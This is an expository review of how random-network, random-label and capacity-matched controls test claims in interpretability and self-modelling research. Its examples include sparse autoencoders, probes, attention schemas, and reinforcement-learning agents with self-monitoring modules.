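*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared the fully trained Pythia-1B, an open language model, with the same model before its first training step. Probes on the trained model's activations were right 94 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for the random model. The tasks included recognising a text's language, a person's profession from a biography and the topic of a news story. The trained model beat a coin toss by 44 percentage points, but 34 of those were available without any training. The remaining 10 points still matter, because they cut the error rate from 16 percent to 6.

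The random score is probably high because an untrained model represents each word fragment, or token, by the same random vector every time it appears. Texts about nursing contain different words from texts about law, so their activations differ on average, and a probe can learn the difference even though the model has had no training on either profession.

*SAEBench* is mainly about sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite another network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a list of thousands. Researchers call these directions features or latents, and hope that each one stands for one concept. To judge latents at scale, researchers often have a language model describe when a latent is active, then test whether the description predicts the latent's activity on new text.

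Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this procedure to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They fitted sparse autoencoders to the trained models and to several random versions, and scored 100 latents from each autoencoder. In many settings the random versions scored about as well as the trained models. The gap was wider in the smallest models than in the largest.

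In one control, Heap and colleagues kept the trained weights but replaced each token's vector with fresh random noise every time the token appeared, and scores fell to near chance. This supports the explanation above, because the random models represented each token consistently, while the noise control did not. They also explain why such structure survives random layers. If activations are a mixture of a few active concepts, multiplying them by a random matrix produces another mixture of the same concepts along different directions.

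Heap and colleagues could tell trained models from random ones with a different measure, how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract ideas. In random models, latents mostly responded to only one or a few tokens. A latent that responds only to the word "river" is very easy to describe, so it gets a high interpretability score even if the model has learned nothing.

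They also made random copies in more than one way. One version used the model's actual starting weights, while others used new weights drawn with the same average and variance as the trained ones. The redrawn versions resembled the trained model more closely on several measures, perhaps because training changes the size of the weights as well as their pattern. An experimenter with both kinds of copy can see how much of a difference comes from size alone.

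Random controls can also test the tool that reads the network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model but froze parts of the autoencoder at random values. They report that these partly random autoencoders match fully trained ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for finding a given concept in a single latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts in the model.

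The word "match" overstates how well the random baselines did. The closest results mostly come from a version whose directions could move during training as long as their cosine similarity to the random starting point stayed at or above 0.8. Training can determine up to 36 percent of such a direction's squared length, which leaves a lot of room to learn. With directions fixed completely, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, and in one design the share of variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58. However, the fully fixed version did equal full training on the single-latent test, with both scoring 0.70 in one setting. Korznikov and colleagues think this is because some of the tens of thousands of random latents will line up with almost any concept by chance.

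When researchers search a network for a unit that tracks the network's own errors, the best unit will look better the more units they search. The baseline therefore has to involve the same search.

### Measures on which the random network fails

Random networks do much worse than trained ones on some other measures. In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) tested whether the sign of a single activation in a language model could identify a concept. They took 175 concepts, such as animals or emotions, each defined by 50 tokens. A concept counted as detectable if the sign of at least one activation, taken alone, separated its tokens from the rest of the vocabulary with a score of at least 0.75. Nearly all the concepts passed in the trained models, compared with 0, 0 and 11 in randomly initialised versions of Qwen 3.5-4B, Gemma 3-4B and Mistral 7B, respectively. The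 control used only one seed, but another seed would be unlikely to close such a large gap.

The projection formula explains much of the conflict with the 84 percent in *SAEBench*. A fitted probe can combine all the activations, so it can undo the mixing caused by a random matrix. A single activation ($k = 1$) keeps on average only $1/d$ of a direction's variance when the data is isotropic. Qwen 3.5-4B has 2,560 activations at each layer, so that share is about 0.04 percent. The random network still contains the information, but it is spread too thinly to be read from any single activation.

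The tasks also differ. Nalagatla and colleagues presented each token alone, and an untrained model has no similarity of meaning to preserve, since its vector for "dog" is no closer to its vector for "cat" than to its vector for "invoice". The *SAEBench* probes worked with whole passages, and the words in a passage indicate its topic.

Vision models show something similar. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) recorded which of 22,248 object images each of 162 models treated as similar, and broke these similarities down into 50 dimensions per model. They measured how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other models. Scores for the models reached 0.54 after a correction for chance, while untrained networks, raw pixels and random noise scored near the minimum. The method finds the main ways a network groups images,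 rather than fitting a probe to a chosen fact. Random networks do not group the images as trained ones do.

A low untrained score therefore means something different for each measure. Suppose a single unit in a trained agent tracks the agent's errors and no unit in the untrained copy does. Training has clearly organised the information, but if a fitted probe can still read the errors from the untrained copy, training did not create it.

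Some measures cannot be used to compare a trained model with a random one. One test in *SAEBench* switches off the latents linked to one category and records how much more accuracy falls for that category than for the others. Autoencoders scored higher on this test when fitted to the random model than when fitted to the trained one. Karvonen and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from this result, because the test measures changes from the probes' starting accuracy, which was much lower on the random model.

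### Random labels and the strength of the probe

A flexible probe may also learn the task by itself and use the network only to tell the inputs apart. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to measure this. One task replaces each word's part of speech with a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so a probe can only memorise the labels. Hewitt and Liang subtracted the accuracy on random labels from the accuracy on the real task and called the difference selectivity. Probes with a hidden layer could memorise many of the random labels, so their high scores on real grammar were weaker evidence about the network than those of linear probes.

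A probe tested on new sentences can still rely on memorised words, because the same words appear in them. Similarly, if every square of a room appears in both the training and test data of a probe for an agent's position, the probe can memorise which activations go with which square. To check for this, an experimenter could give each square a random colour and train another probe to name the colour. If the colour probe does as well as the position probe, the position score is weak evidence that the network represents space in an orderly way.

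An untrained copy can also help show whether a probe is so strong that it solves the task by itself. In the maze study, linear probes did poorly and accuracy rose with each added layer up to four. But the larger probe failed on the untrained network, so it was probably not working out the maze by itself.

*Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) uses a more recent variant of the random-label control that leaves out the network. The paper uses probes to read physical quantities such as position and velocity from the internal states of several models. The control probe instead receives the true physical state as input and has to predict shuffled targets. Because it doesn't use any model's activations, one control can serve for all the models, providing a baseline error for a probe that has nothing real to learn. However, a probe on an encoder with random weights could also beat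 that baseline.

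## Adding self-prediction to training: extra capacity and random targets

Unlike a probe, which leaves the network it reads unchanged, a self-prediction loss also changes the layers that do the main task. Premakumar and colleagues claim that adding this loss makes networks simpler. They compared networks that only classified with networks that also predicted their own activations, and tried several values of $w_s$, the weight of the self-prediction term in the loss.

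### What self-prediction did to three classifiers

The first task was recognising handwritten digits from MNIST. The networks for this task had one hidden layer of 64 to 512 units and had to predict the whole layer. The second task was sorting small colour photographs from CIFAR-10 into ten categories, using ResNet-18, a standard image network, with one more hidden layer added. The third was judging whether film reviews from IMDB were favourable, using a small text network. The researchers trained every version ten times.

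They measured complexity in two ways. The simpler measure was the standard deviation of the weights in the last layer. A small standard deviation means that many weights are close to zero and have little effect.

The other measure, the real log canonical threshold (RLCT), describes how many of a network's parameters effectively matter. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of weight settings near the trained ones whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks,

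$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

up to a logarithmic factor, and the exponent $\lambda$ is the RLCT. Suppose that a model has two weights and its loss is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$. The settings with a loss below $\varepsilon$ form a disc of area $\pi\varepsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$. If the loss is only $w_1^2$, the second weight has no effect, the settings form a strip of width $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, and $\lambda = 1/2$. In simple cases like these, each weight that matters adds one half.

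Self-prediction lowered both the RLCT and the spread of the weights on all three tasks. The RLCT usually fell further as $w_s$ rose. The spread followed that pattern for digits and reviews, but not consistently for photographs. Accuracy stayed about the same or fell slightly on the two image tasks and rose slightly on the reviews.

The exceptions were the digit networks with 64 or 128 hidden units. At the two highest values of $w_s$, 20 and 50, these networks largely failed to learn the digits, and their RLCT values were anomalous. Premakumar and colleagues think the side task kept these networks from learning the main one. The RLCT is only meaningful near a minimum of the loss, and these networks had probably not reached one.

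The RLCT values are also estimates. A sampling program takes random steps around the trained weights and records how much the loss rises. The researchers chose its step size and range partly by looking at the loss curves, and its acceptance rate, a standard check, was lower than they expected. The ranking of the networks is probably more reliable than the values, since the researchers used the same settings for every network on a given task. But a step size that suits one network may not suit another with smaller weights.

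### Would a penalty on activations do the same?

The research team also described the work in a forum post, *Self-prediction acts as an emergent regularizer*. A regulariser is anything in training that pushes a network towards simpler solutions. One commenter described how the loss could fall without any self-modelling. The network could always predict that its activations are zero, and training could then make that prediction true by shrinking them. The self-prediction loss would then work as a penalty on large activations. The commenter asked whether a direct penalty on activation size, $\lVert a \rVert^2$, would simplify the networks as much.

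The team replied with some algebra. If the predicted layer feeds straight into the output layer, the prediction is $Wa + b$, and the loss is

$$\lVert Wa + b - a \rVert^2 = \lVert Ea + b \rVert^2, \qquad E = W - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which copies its input. With $b = 0$, the gradient on the prediction weights is $2EAA^\top$, where $A$ holds the activations for all the training examples. It depends on how the activations vary together, and the team argues that this makes self-prediction more than a constraint on their size.

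But this gradient adjusts only the prediction weights, which the researchers removed before measuring complexity. The rest of the network receives the gradient on the activations, which is $2E^\top E a$ for self-prediction and $2a$ for the plain penalty. These two gradients are identical when $W = 0$ and similar on average when $W$ holds small random numbers, as it does at the start of training.

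For a single unit with activation $a$ and prediction $wa$, the loss is $(w-1)^2a^2$ and the gradient on $a$ is $2(w-1)^2a$. This gradient equals that of the plain penalty at $w = 0$, but is a quarter as large at $w = 0.5$ and only 1 percent as large at $w = 0.9$. So self-prediction of this kind starts out as an activation penalty, which fades as the network learns to copy the activation.

Another reader asked why the prediction weights don't become the identity matrix, since copying would give a perfect score. The team answered that $W - I$ stays above zero throughout training, which they attribute to local optima and a balance with the main task. The algebra suggests instead that $W$ can differ from the identity in directions where the activations are always zero, because nothing in the data corrects it there. Let $E = W - I$. Once the prediction weights have fully settled, $EAA^\top = 0$.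 Multiplying on the right by $E^\top$ gives $(EA)(EA)^\top = 0$, which is possible only if $EA = 0$. The predictions are then perfect on the training examples, and the self-prediction loss no longer changes the activations.

If that is right, the simplification must come from an earlier stage of training or from training that stopped before the predictions were perfect. The size of the self-prediction error would help distinguish these two possibilities, but as a third reader pointed out, the paper reports only the accuracy on the main task. The argument also applies only when the output layer can copy the predicted layer directly, and the team says the benefits persisted when the networks predicted earlier layers.

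Premakumar and colleagues found that networks trained with self-prediction had smaller last-layer weights, which counts somewhat against the plain-penalty explanation. If training only shrank the activations, the last layer would need larger weights to classify with equal confidence. The result isn't decisive, because a classifier can become less confident without losing accuracy.

Another explanation, from the third reader, is that the side task may have used up spare capacity that would otherwise go into overfitting, or memorising quirks of the training data. The digit networks were larger than necessary, since even the smallest baseline was close to 100 percent accurate. If this explanation is right, any demanding side task should have the same effect.

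### The two arms that would decide it

The first missing arm is the plain activation penalty. The second is a random-target control, in which the network predicts the activations of another network that has the same architecture and receives the same images, but whose weights stay at their random initial values. The number of predictions and the form of the loss stay the same, and the experimenter can rescale the targets to match the range of the real activations. The main network can learn to predict these targets but cannot make them simpler.

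If the penalty lowers complexity as much as self-prediction does, shrinking the activations is enough to explain the result. If the frozen targets lower it as much, a demanding side task is enough. If neither does, the effect probably depends on the network predicting states that it can also change, the explanation Premakumar and colleagues prefer. Each arm needs to be compared with the baseline as well as with self-prediction, because frozen random targets may force a network to keep image details that it doesn't need for classification, which could raise its complexity. Self-prediction would then seem to lower complexity relative to this control even if it had no effect.

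The team called the comparison with an activation penalty "a great idea" and said they would add it to their plans. The 2024 version of the paper includes neither arm. A journal version followed in 2026.

Tomaszewski has since compared a different kind of self-model with ordinary regularisation. In an earlier part of that project, image classifiers learned to predict which repairs to their own structure would best protect them from damage. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, choosing repairs with these predictions worked better than using the same budget to try repairs directly. On CIFAR-10, with 82 runs, the advantage was about zero. Dropout, a regulariser that switches off random units during training, made the networks substantially more robust than the self-model did. These results don't explain the simplification in Premakumar and colleagues' networks, but they show why self-models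 should also be compared with standard regularisers.

### Attention schemas and added complexity

Premakumar and colleagues suggest that if a network becomes easier for itself to predict, it should also become easier for others to predict. Graziano's group tested this with attention schemas, which are models of a network's own attention. *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (Farrell, Ziman and Graziano, 2024) used image classifiers built around transformer attention, which sets how strongly each patch of the image influences the others. Some networks had an extra recurrent module that predicted the network's final attention and also switched off some of the attention scores. Predicting attention made up 5 percent of the training loss.

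One network, the sender, classified images while the researchers recorded its attention scores. A second network, the receiver, had to tell real recordings from shuffled ones. The receiver had also learned to classify images first, and the researchers trained only its final block on the new task. Each figure below is the average of 27 measurements, and guessing would score 50 percent.

| | Receiver without a schema | Receiver with a schema |
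|---|---|---|
| Sender without a schema | 52.8% | 54.6% |
| Sender with a schema | 70.6% | 80.9% |

A schema in the sender added 18 to 26 points. A schema in the receiver added 10 points when the sender had one too and 2 points when it didn't. Farrell and colleagues conclude that a schema makes a network better at judging attention and, above all, makes the network's own attention easier for others to judge.

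The module makes a network larger, and this added complexity might explain the result, so Farrell and colleagues ran a second experiment to test that. Networks that had learned one image task, such as telling golf balls from garbage trucks, now learned another image task instead of the attention task. Networks with and without a schema did about equally well ($p = 0.46$). Farrell and colleagues take this as evidence that the schema helps specifically with attention.

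The tie is weak evidence because, by their own calculation, the test had only about an 11 percent chance of detecting a difference as large as the one they observed. It also suggests only that the larger network isn't better at learning every new task. An equally large network without self-prediction might still have done as well on the attention task, and the study has no capacity-matched control to test that.

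The second experiment also has no bearing on the sender, where the effect was largest, because the sender never learns a second task. The editing of scores, rather than self-knowledge, could plausibly explain the sender's effect. The recordings from networks with a schema contained edited scores, many of which the module could have set to zero, while the recordings from the other networks contained unedited scores. Shuffling zeros and non-zeros may be easier to detect than shuffling scores that vary smoothly. The right control would keep the recurrent module and its editing but drop the prediction loss, or train the predictions on random targets. If the control's recordings were as easy to judge as those from networks with a schema, the editing would explain the gain.

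In a third experiment, pairs of networks coloured in an image together. They earned a shared reward for newly coloured pixels and lost some of it when both chose the same pixel in the same turn. Pairs in which both networks had a schema earned 2.04 on average, mixed pairs 1.91, and pairs without schemas 1.76. In the mixed pairs, the network without a schema was the one that learned to colour more and more pixels, which suggests that its partner had become easier to predict. The same two explanations remain open, because these networks had the same underlying structure as those in the first experiment.

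### Side tasks in agents that learn from rewards

Rewards often give a reinforcement learning agent little information, so a side task can matter more for the agent than for a classifier. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a training method in which the part of the agent that estimates future reward also predicts its own next internal state. This prediction task was crucial for learning in some environments and harmful in others. The paper suggests that the task may help the network retain information when rewards are uninformative. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that no theory guarantees that a side task will help the main one.

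Random targets can also help. *Learning State Representations from Random Deep Action-conditional Predictions* (2021) trained agents to predict random features of what they would observe after random sequences of actions. These agents performed about as well as agents with the best hand-designed side tasks. In some runs, only the random predictions, not the reward, shaped the agent's internal representation, and the representation was still useful for the main task. A tie between a self-model and a random-target control can therefore mean either that both helped or that neither did, and an arm with no side task is needed to tell which.

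### A predator-prey agent with three monitors

Xie's study includes both of those arms and a capacity-matched control, which makes it one of the most complete tests of an added self-model. The agent lives on a ring 100 units long with five food sources and two predators, and at each step it can move left or right or stay. It gains 1 point for food, loses 5 when a predator catches it, and loses more in a danger zone that sweeps around the ring. In a harder, changing version, the predators alternate between fast and slow phases, 30 percent of the food is poisonous but looks the same as the rest, and the agent's observations are noisy and incomplete.

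The agent's memory has three recurrent layers of 32 units each, which change at different speeds. Every ten steps, a small attention network called the workspace shares information among the layers. Xie added three modules to this agent.

- The *metacognition module* outputs a confidence, an uncertainty and a weight for each memory layer. It also predicts the next state of the memory, and the error of this prediction is its "surprise" signal.
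- The *temporal self-model* compresses all 96 memory values into 16 numbers and uses them to predict the memory's state five steps ahead. It also scores how predictable each layer is.
- The *subjective duration module* outputs a "felt time" that slightly changes the discount factor, the number that sets how much the agent values later rewards compared with immediate ones.

In the original design, which Xie calls the add-on design, the agent receives the modules' outputs as inputs alongside its observations. The later integrated design builds them into the decision process. Xie compared these two designs with four other arms, training 20 agents in each arm, each with a different seed. The score is food items eaten divided by deaths over the whole training run. The table gives the mean score and the standard deviation between seeds.

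| Arm | Standard world, 10,000 steps | Standard world, 50,000 steps | Changing world, 10,000 steps | Changing world, 50,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add-on modules | 0.75 ± 0.32 | 1.34 ± 0.82 | 0.87 ± 0.18 | 0.90 ± 0.20 |
| Integrated modules | | 1.56 ± 0.90 | 0.84 ± 0.19 | 1.08 ± 0.35 |
| No modules | 0.74 ± 0.22 | 1.38 ± 1.02 | 0.90 ± 0.28 | 1.03 ± 0.32 |
| Capacity-matched | 0.86 ± 0.53 | 1.33 ± 0.94 | 0.93 ± 0.32 | 1.18 ± 0.40 |
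| Random-target | 0.85 ± 0.36 | 1.21 ± 0.76 | 0.91 ± 0.22 | 0.98 ± 0.30 |
| One memory speed | 0.87 ± 0.45 | | | |

A score near 1 is poor, since the penalty for being caught is five times the most an agent can earn from a meal. The add-on modules never produced a significant improvement over having no modules. In the changing world at 50,000 steps, the add-on agents scored 0.90 and the agents trained on random targets scored 0.98, so there is no sign that learning about themselves helped the add-on agents there. With 20 seeds per arm, though, the experiment could reliably detect only fairly large differences.

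Xie doesn't say whether the random-target arm used new targets at every step, which would make it a weak control for the extra gradient.

A common way to compare two arms is Cohen's $d$, the difference between their means divided by their typical standard deviation. For the integrated and add-on agents in the last column,

$$d = \frac{1.08 - 0.90}{\sqrt{(0.35^2 + 0.20^2)/2}} = \frac{0.18}{0.285} \approx 0.63$$

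Xie reports 0.62, and the small discrepancy is due to rounding in the table. The same formula gives a larger effect for a comparison that Xie doesn't report, between the capacity-matched and add-on agents:

$$d = \frac{1.18 - 0.90}{\sqrt{(0.40^2 + 0.20^2)/2}} = \frac{0.28}{0.316} \approx 0.89$$

A standard significance test on these rounded figures gives $p \approx 0.009$. The difference would not be significant after a strict correction for all ten possible comparisons between the five arms in the column, but it is the largest of the ten. The capacity-matched agents had only about 3 percent more parameters than the add-on agents, so size alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The added parameters seem to have been more useful in the agent's memory than in modules that monitored it.

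Xie also tried the add-on modules in a two-dimensional world, where agents scored 0.041 with the modules and 0.057 without them. All the agents had barely learned to survive, so the result is weak evidence about self-monitoring.

### Why the agent ignored its monitors

Xie first checked the modules' outputs and found that they hardly changed. In one agent, confidence stayed around 0.47 with a standard deviation of 0.002 over 10,000 steps, and no agent's confidence varied much more than that. The weights on the memory layers were also nearly constant, even around deaths. Felt time did vary, between 0.73 and 0.91, but the discount factor stayed between 0.99009 and 0.99027, so the agent's planning horizon varied only between about 101 and 103 steps. Even with a well-trained module, the formula would have kept the effect small, since a felt time of 2 would only have lowered the discount factor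 to 0.989.

A constant signal carries no information, but the agent might still respond if the signal changed. To test this, Xie shifted each module's output by 0.5 and measured the change in the agent's action probabilities. For confidence, the shift was about 200 times the usual standard deviation. The average Kullback-Leibler divergence was below $10^{-5}$, so the probability of any action moved by at most about 0.2 percentage points on average.

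This test may have missed some of the signal's influence on the agent. Xie reports recomputing only the policy head, the last part of the agent, which turns its memory state into action probabilities. In the add-on design, the modules' outputs enter earlier, with the observations, so a shifted signal might have influenced the agent through its memory over the following steps. Still, a signal that never changes cannot inform the agent's choices by any route, so the first finding does not depend on the second.

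Xie's explanation for both findings is that the signals were redundant, since they only re-encoded what was already in the agent's memory. A simplified policy shows why training has no reason to use such a signal. Let the action scores be $s = Uh + vm$, where $h$ is the memory state, $m$ is a module's output and $U$ and $v$ are weights. If $m$ is constant, $vm$ only adds a fixed amount to each score, which an ordinary bias could do. If $m$ is a linear function of the memory, $m = g^\top h$, then

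$$s = Uh + v\,g^\top h = (U + v\,g^\top)h$$

and the agent can get exactly the same scores by adjusting $U$ and leaving $m$ out. A module could help by computing something that the policy cannot easily compute for itself. But early in training its output is close to arbitrary, and the policy can already improve by using the memory directly.

Confidence also stayed constant for a simpler reason. The metacognition module's only loss was for its surprise prediction, so no loss trained the confidence output to match how well the agent was doing. That output could learn only through its effect on behaviour, which provides almost no training signal when the agent ignores the output. The subjective duration module had no loss of its own either. Xie's null result is therefore a weak test of accurate confidence, because these agents never had it. It is a better test of the temporal self-model, which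 did train on the agent's own states.

That module's errors fell during training, and it came to rate the slow memory layer as more predictable than the fast one. Xie notes that this ordering follows from the architecture. With steps of average length, the slow layer keeps about 95 percent of its old state over the five-step prediction window, while the fast layer keeps about 40 percent. An untrained agent would probably show the same ordering, so this is weak evidence that the agent learned about itself from experience.

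### Putting the outputs on the decision path

The integrated design makes the modules harder for the agent to bypass. Low confidence now makes the agent explore more during training. The workspace now shares information when surprise exceeds a learned threshold, rather than on a fixed schedule. The policy head receives a blend of the three memory layers, weighted by their predictability scores, and the temporal self-model's prediction for the slowest layer.

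In the changing world this raised the score from 0.90 to 1.08. The integrated agent beat the add-on agent on 13 of the 20 seeds, with $p = 0.06$. Xie then integrated one module's output at a time. The self-model's route to the policy head gave 1.04, which is most of the gain, while the confidence route gave 0.96 and the surprise route 0.94. The separate gains over the add-on agent add up to 0.24, more than the 0.18 from all three together. If anything, this suggests that the routes overlap, although Xie calls them complementary. Differences this small could easily be noise.

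However, the integrated agents did not significantly outperform agents with no modules, which scored 1.03 ($p = 0.67$). The capacity-matched agents scored slightly higher than both. Xie concludes that integration mostly undid the harm of the add-on design, and suggests that the harm came from the self-prediction losses pulling the memory layers away from what the agent needed to choose actions. But the integrated agents still had those losses, so either the new routes made up for the harm or the add-on agents' low score was partly chance. The difference between agents with add-on modules and agents with none was not significant ($p = 0.14$), and it nearly disappeared in the standard world.

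The new design also added capacity. Xie writes that it needed no new parameters apart from the surprise threshold, but the reported total rises from about 37,400 to about 38,400. The increase comes from the policy head, which now takes 64 inputs instead of 32. Connecting the extra 32 inputs to its 32 hidden units takes 1,024 weights. The random-target arm can't separate the effect of this extra capacity from the effect of what the self-model learned, because it belongs to the original add-on comparison and so differs from the integrated arm in wiring as well as targets.

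### The missing random-feature arm

Xie suggests a control that would feed the policy head random features of the same size as the self-model's predictions. To isolate the effect of those predictions, the control should keep all three modules, their losses and the blend of memory layers, and replace only the 32 predicted values with random ones.

Using fresh noise as the random features at every step would test whether a wider policy head helps even when the extra inputs are useless. The head would probably learn to ignore them, and the agent might score lower than the integrated agent simply because its extra inputs carry no information. A stricter version would pass the agent's 96 memory values through a frozen random module that outputs 32 numbers in a similar range. The policy head would then get extra access to the memory, as it does from the self-model, but without any learned prediction.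 This version's score in the changing world would be the most informative.

| Score with frozen random features | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| About 1.08 | The extra inputs explain the self-model's contribution, and its training adds nothing |
| Between 0.90 and 1.08 | The extra inputs explain part of the gain, and training the self-model may explain the rest |
| About 0.90 | The gain depends on what the self-model learned to predict |
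| Well below 0.90 | The random features disrupted the policy, so the comparison is uninformative |

These readings would need enough seeds to tell the scores apart. A score near 1.08 would also not show what the other two routes contribute, because both would still be in place.

Even if the self-model accounted for all of the integrated agent's improvement over the add-on agent, the integrated agent would still perform only about as well as an agent with no self-monitoring. To show that learned self-knowledge is useful in this world, Xie would need the integrated agent to beat both the agent with random features and the agent with no self-monitoring.

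## Removing or scrambling a self-model after training

Lesioning or scrambling a self-model tests whether an already trained agent depends on it, whereas Xie trained new agents for every experimental arm. In some architectures, however, how the components are connected determines the result before the test is run.

### One trained agent, four runs

The experimenter runs the trained agent on the same trials four times. One run leaves the agent intact. The other three each replace the self-model's output, one with zeros, one with random numbers of the same mean and spread, and one with the self-model's own outputs from other trials.

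Some experimenters add random numbers to the output instead of replacing it, which leaves part of the original information in place. Li and Janson call this partial ablation. They call it total ablation when the output is replaced with something independent of the current input, such as zeros, noise or the output from a randomly chosen other trial.

Each run needs one score for the task and another for self-knowledge. If both fall, the change may simply have broken the agent. A common score for self-knowledge is the Type-2 AUROC, the chance that an agent is more confident on a randomly chosen right answer than on a randomly chosen wrong one:

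$$\text{AUROC} = P(c_R > c_W) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(c_R = c_W)$$

Here $c_R$ is the confidence on the right answer, $c_W$ is the confidence on the wrong one, and a tie counts as half. Suppose an agent gives confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 on three right answers, and 0.7 and 0.3 on two wrong ones. The right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six pairs, so the score is 0.83. A score of 0.5 means no insight and 1 means perfect insight. The score depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving them all would not change it.

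### Agents that bet on their own answers

Phua ran this kind of test on 20 agents, each trained from a different seed. Each agent sees a 7 by 7 patch of its grid world. It keeps information in a recurrent layer of 64 units and in a workspace, a shared memory with four slots of 16 numbers each. The self-model turns 89 inputs into a code of 64 numbers. The inputs are 64 numbers from the recurrent layer, 16 that summarise the workspace, the scores of the seven possible actions and two measures of uncertainty.

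In each trial one of two cues appears briefly, sometimes clearly and sometimes faintly. The agent moves to one of two zones to indicate which cue it saw. On half the trials it must also give a confidence between 0 and 1. A confidence above 0.5 counts as a bet, which wins 1 point if the answer was right and loses 1 if it was wrong. At 0.5 or below, the agent declines the bet and earns nothing.

Over 4,000 episodes, the agents learned by imitating a program that always output the correct action, not from these points. A separate loss trained the confidence output to predict whether the agent's own intended answer was right, so the target described the agent rather than the program.

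| Self-model's output | Task accuracy (mean ± standard deviation) | Type-2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 88.5% ± 4.0 | 0.92 |
| Replaced with zeros | 88.2% ± 3.7 | 0.50 |
| Noise or permuted outputs | | About 0.50 |

The lesion lowered the AUROC by 0.42, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.38 to 0.45. Without the self-model, the agents gave nearly the same confidence, about 0.54, on every trial. Phua calls this a synthetic version of blindsight and regards it as support for higher-order theories of consciousness.

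Losing insight would have lowered the agents' scores only slightly. A constant confidence of 0.54 is just high enough for an agent to bet every time, and an agent that does so and is right 88.2 percent of the time earns $0.882 - 0.118 = 0.764$ points per bet. With perfect insight, it would decline every losing bet and earn 0.882. In a separate evaluation, the intact agents declined only 4.4 percent of bets, so self-knowledge earned them at most 0.044 points more per opportunity than always betting would have. The agents used their self-model to set their confidence, but doing so could add little to their scores in this game.

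### Why the wiring fixed both results

Call the self-model's code $z$. Since the confidence output reads nothing else, the confidence is $c = f(z)$. If the experimenter replaces $z$ with something unrelated to the current trial, confidence has the same distribution on right and wrong answers. A right answer is then as likely to have the higher confidence as the lower one:

$$P(c_R > c_W) = P(c_W > c_R)$$

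These two probabilities and the probability of a tie add up to 1, so

$$2P(c_R > c_W) + P(c_R = c_W) = 1$$

and halving both sides gives an AUROC of exactly 0.5. With zeros, every comparison is a tie, which is why the lesioned score was 0.50 for all 20 seeds. With substituted noise or outputs from other trials, the score is 0.5 on average and varies a little because the number of trials is finite.

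The stable accuracy also follows from the agent's design. In this experiment, the part that chooses actions reads the workspace directly and bypasses the self-model. Phua chose this arrangement so that the lesion would leave task performance intact. The 0.3-percentage-point difference is presumably chance variation between test runs.

The lesion confirms that the agent's software is wired as described, with no hidden route to the confidence output. The intact score of 0.92 is the informative number because it shows that the self-model's code carries information about whether the answer is right, though it doesn't show that the self-model had to learn anything to provide that information.

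If the system had used a frozen random module instead of the self-model and trained only the confidence output, zeroing the module would also have reduced the AUROC to 0.50.

| | AUROC intact | AUROC with zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Trained self-model | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Frozen random module with a trained confidence output | Not measured | 0.50 by construction |

The score in the unmeasured cell could be high. The module's inputs include two ready-made measures of uncertainty and the action scores, where a narrow gap between the best two suggests that the answer may be wrong. According to the formula for random layers, compressing 89 numbers into 64 keeps 72 percent of a direction's variance on average, even if the inputs vary equally in every direction.

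Phua hypothesized that the self-model filters information "rather than acting as a passive passthrough or random projection", but the study reports no control with a frozen random module for the betting task. An experimenter could easily add one by replacing the self-model in each of the 20 trained agents with a random module whose outputs have a similar range, then retraining only the confidence output. Because actions bypass the module in this task, the replacement could not reduce accuracy.

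That experiment would test only the self-model's weights, because the rest of the agent would still have trained alongside the original self-model. A simpler baseline would take confidence directly from the action scores or the two measures of uncertainty.

### The permutation and PCA results

Phua gives two results to support the claim that the self-model's learned content matters. The first is that noise and permutation also reduced the AUROC to about 0.50, so an active pathway is not enough. That conclusion is correct, but by the argument above, any replacement unrelated to the trial must have this effect. Scrambling a frozen random module would give the same result.

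Phua describes the second of these manipulations only as a permutation. The guarantee applies if it moved outputs between trials. If it reordered the 64 numbers within each code, the information would remain, but in a form the confidence output could not read. A score near 0.50 would then show that the confidence output had learned this particular code, as one trained on a random code also would.

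The second defence is a comparison with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most, without using labels. Phua found that the self-model's 64 outputs varied along only about two independent directions, and compared the outputs with a PCA summary of matching size. The self-model predicted better than the PCA summary whether answers were right or wrong, with an AUROC advantage of 5.1 percent.

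This is the study's best evidence for learned content, because PCA could have done just as well, but the advantage is small. If the reported advantage means 0.051 and the self-model scored 0.92, PCA scored about 0.87, so its lead over chance was almost 90 percent as large as the self-model's. Phua gives no margin of error for the difference. Limiting PCA to two directions also makes it a weaker comparison than a random module with 64 outputs, which would not depend on choosing the right two.

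Phua describes the compression as a reduction of about 98 percent, from 89 dimensions to two. This compares the number of inputs with the number of directions along which the output really varies. If the inputs also vary along only a few directions, much of the compression happened before the self-model, and a random module's output would look similarly compact.

In one unusual seed, the agent had no insight even with its self-model intact. Phua found almost no difference in the workspace between right and wrong answers, but a linear probe on the workspace predicted whether answers were right better than the self-model did. Phua suggests that the self-model amplifies strong signals and destroys weak ones. Because this was only one agent, the probe's advantage could also be due to chance. The result is still a reason to include an arm in which the confidence output reads the workspace directly,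 since higher-order theories predict that such an agent would have less insight.

Phua also removed the workspace while leaving the self-model in place, and the AUROC fell from 0.856 to 0.49. The wiring did not guarantee this result, because the self-model still received the recurrent layer's activity. The intact score was 0.856 in this comparison, rather than 0.92, because a few agents made no mistakes. The AUROC is undefined for such agents, and Phua counted them as 0.5. About three of them among the 20 would explain the difference.

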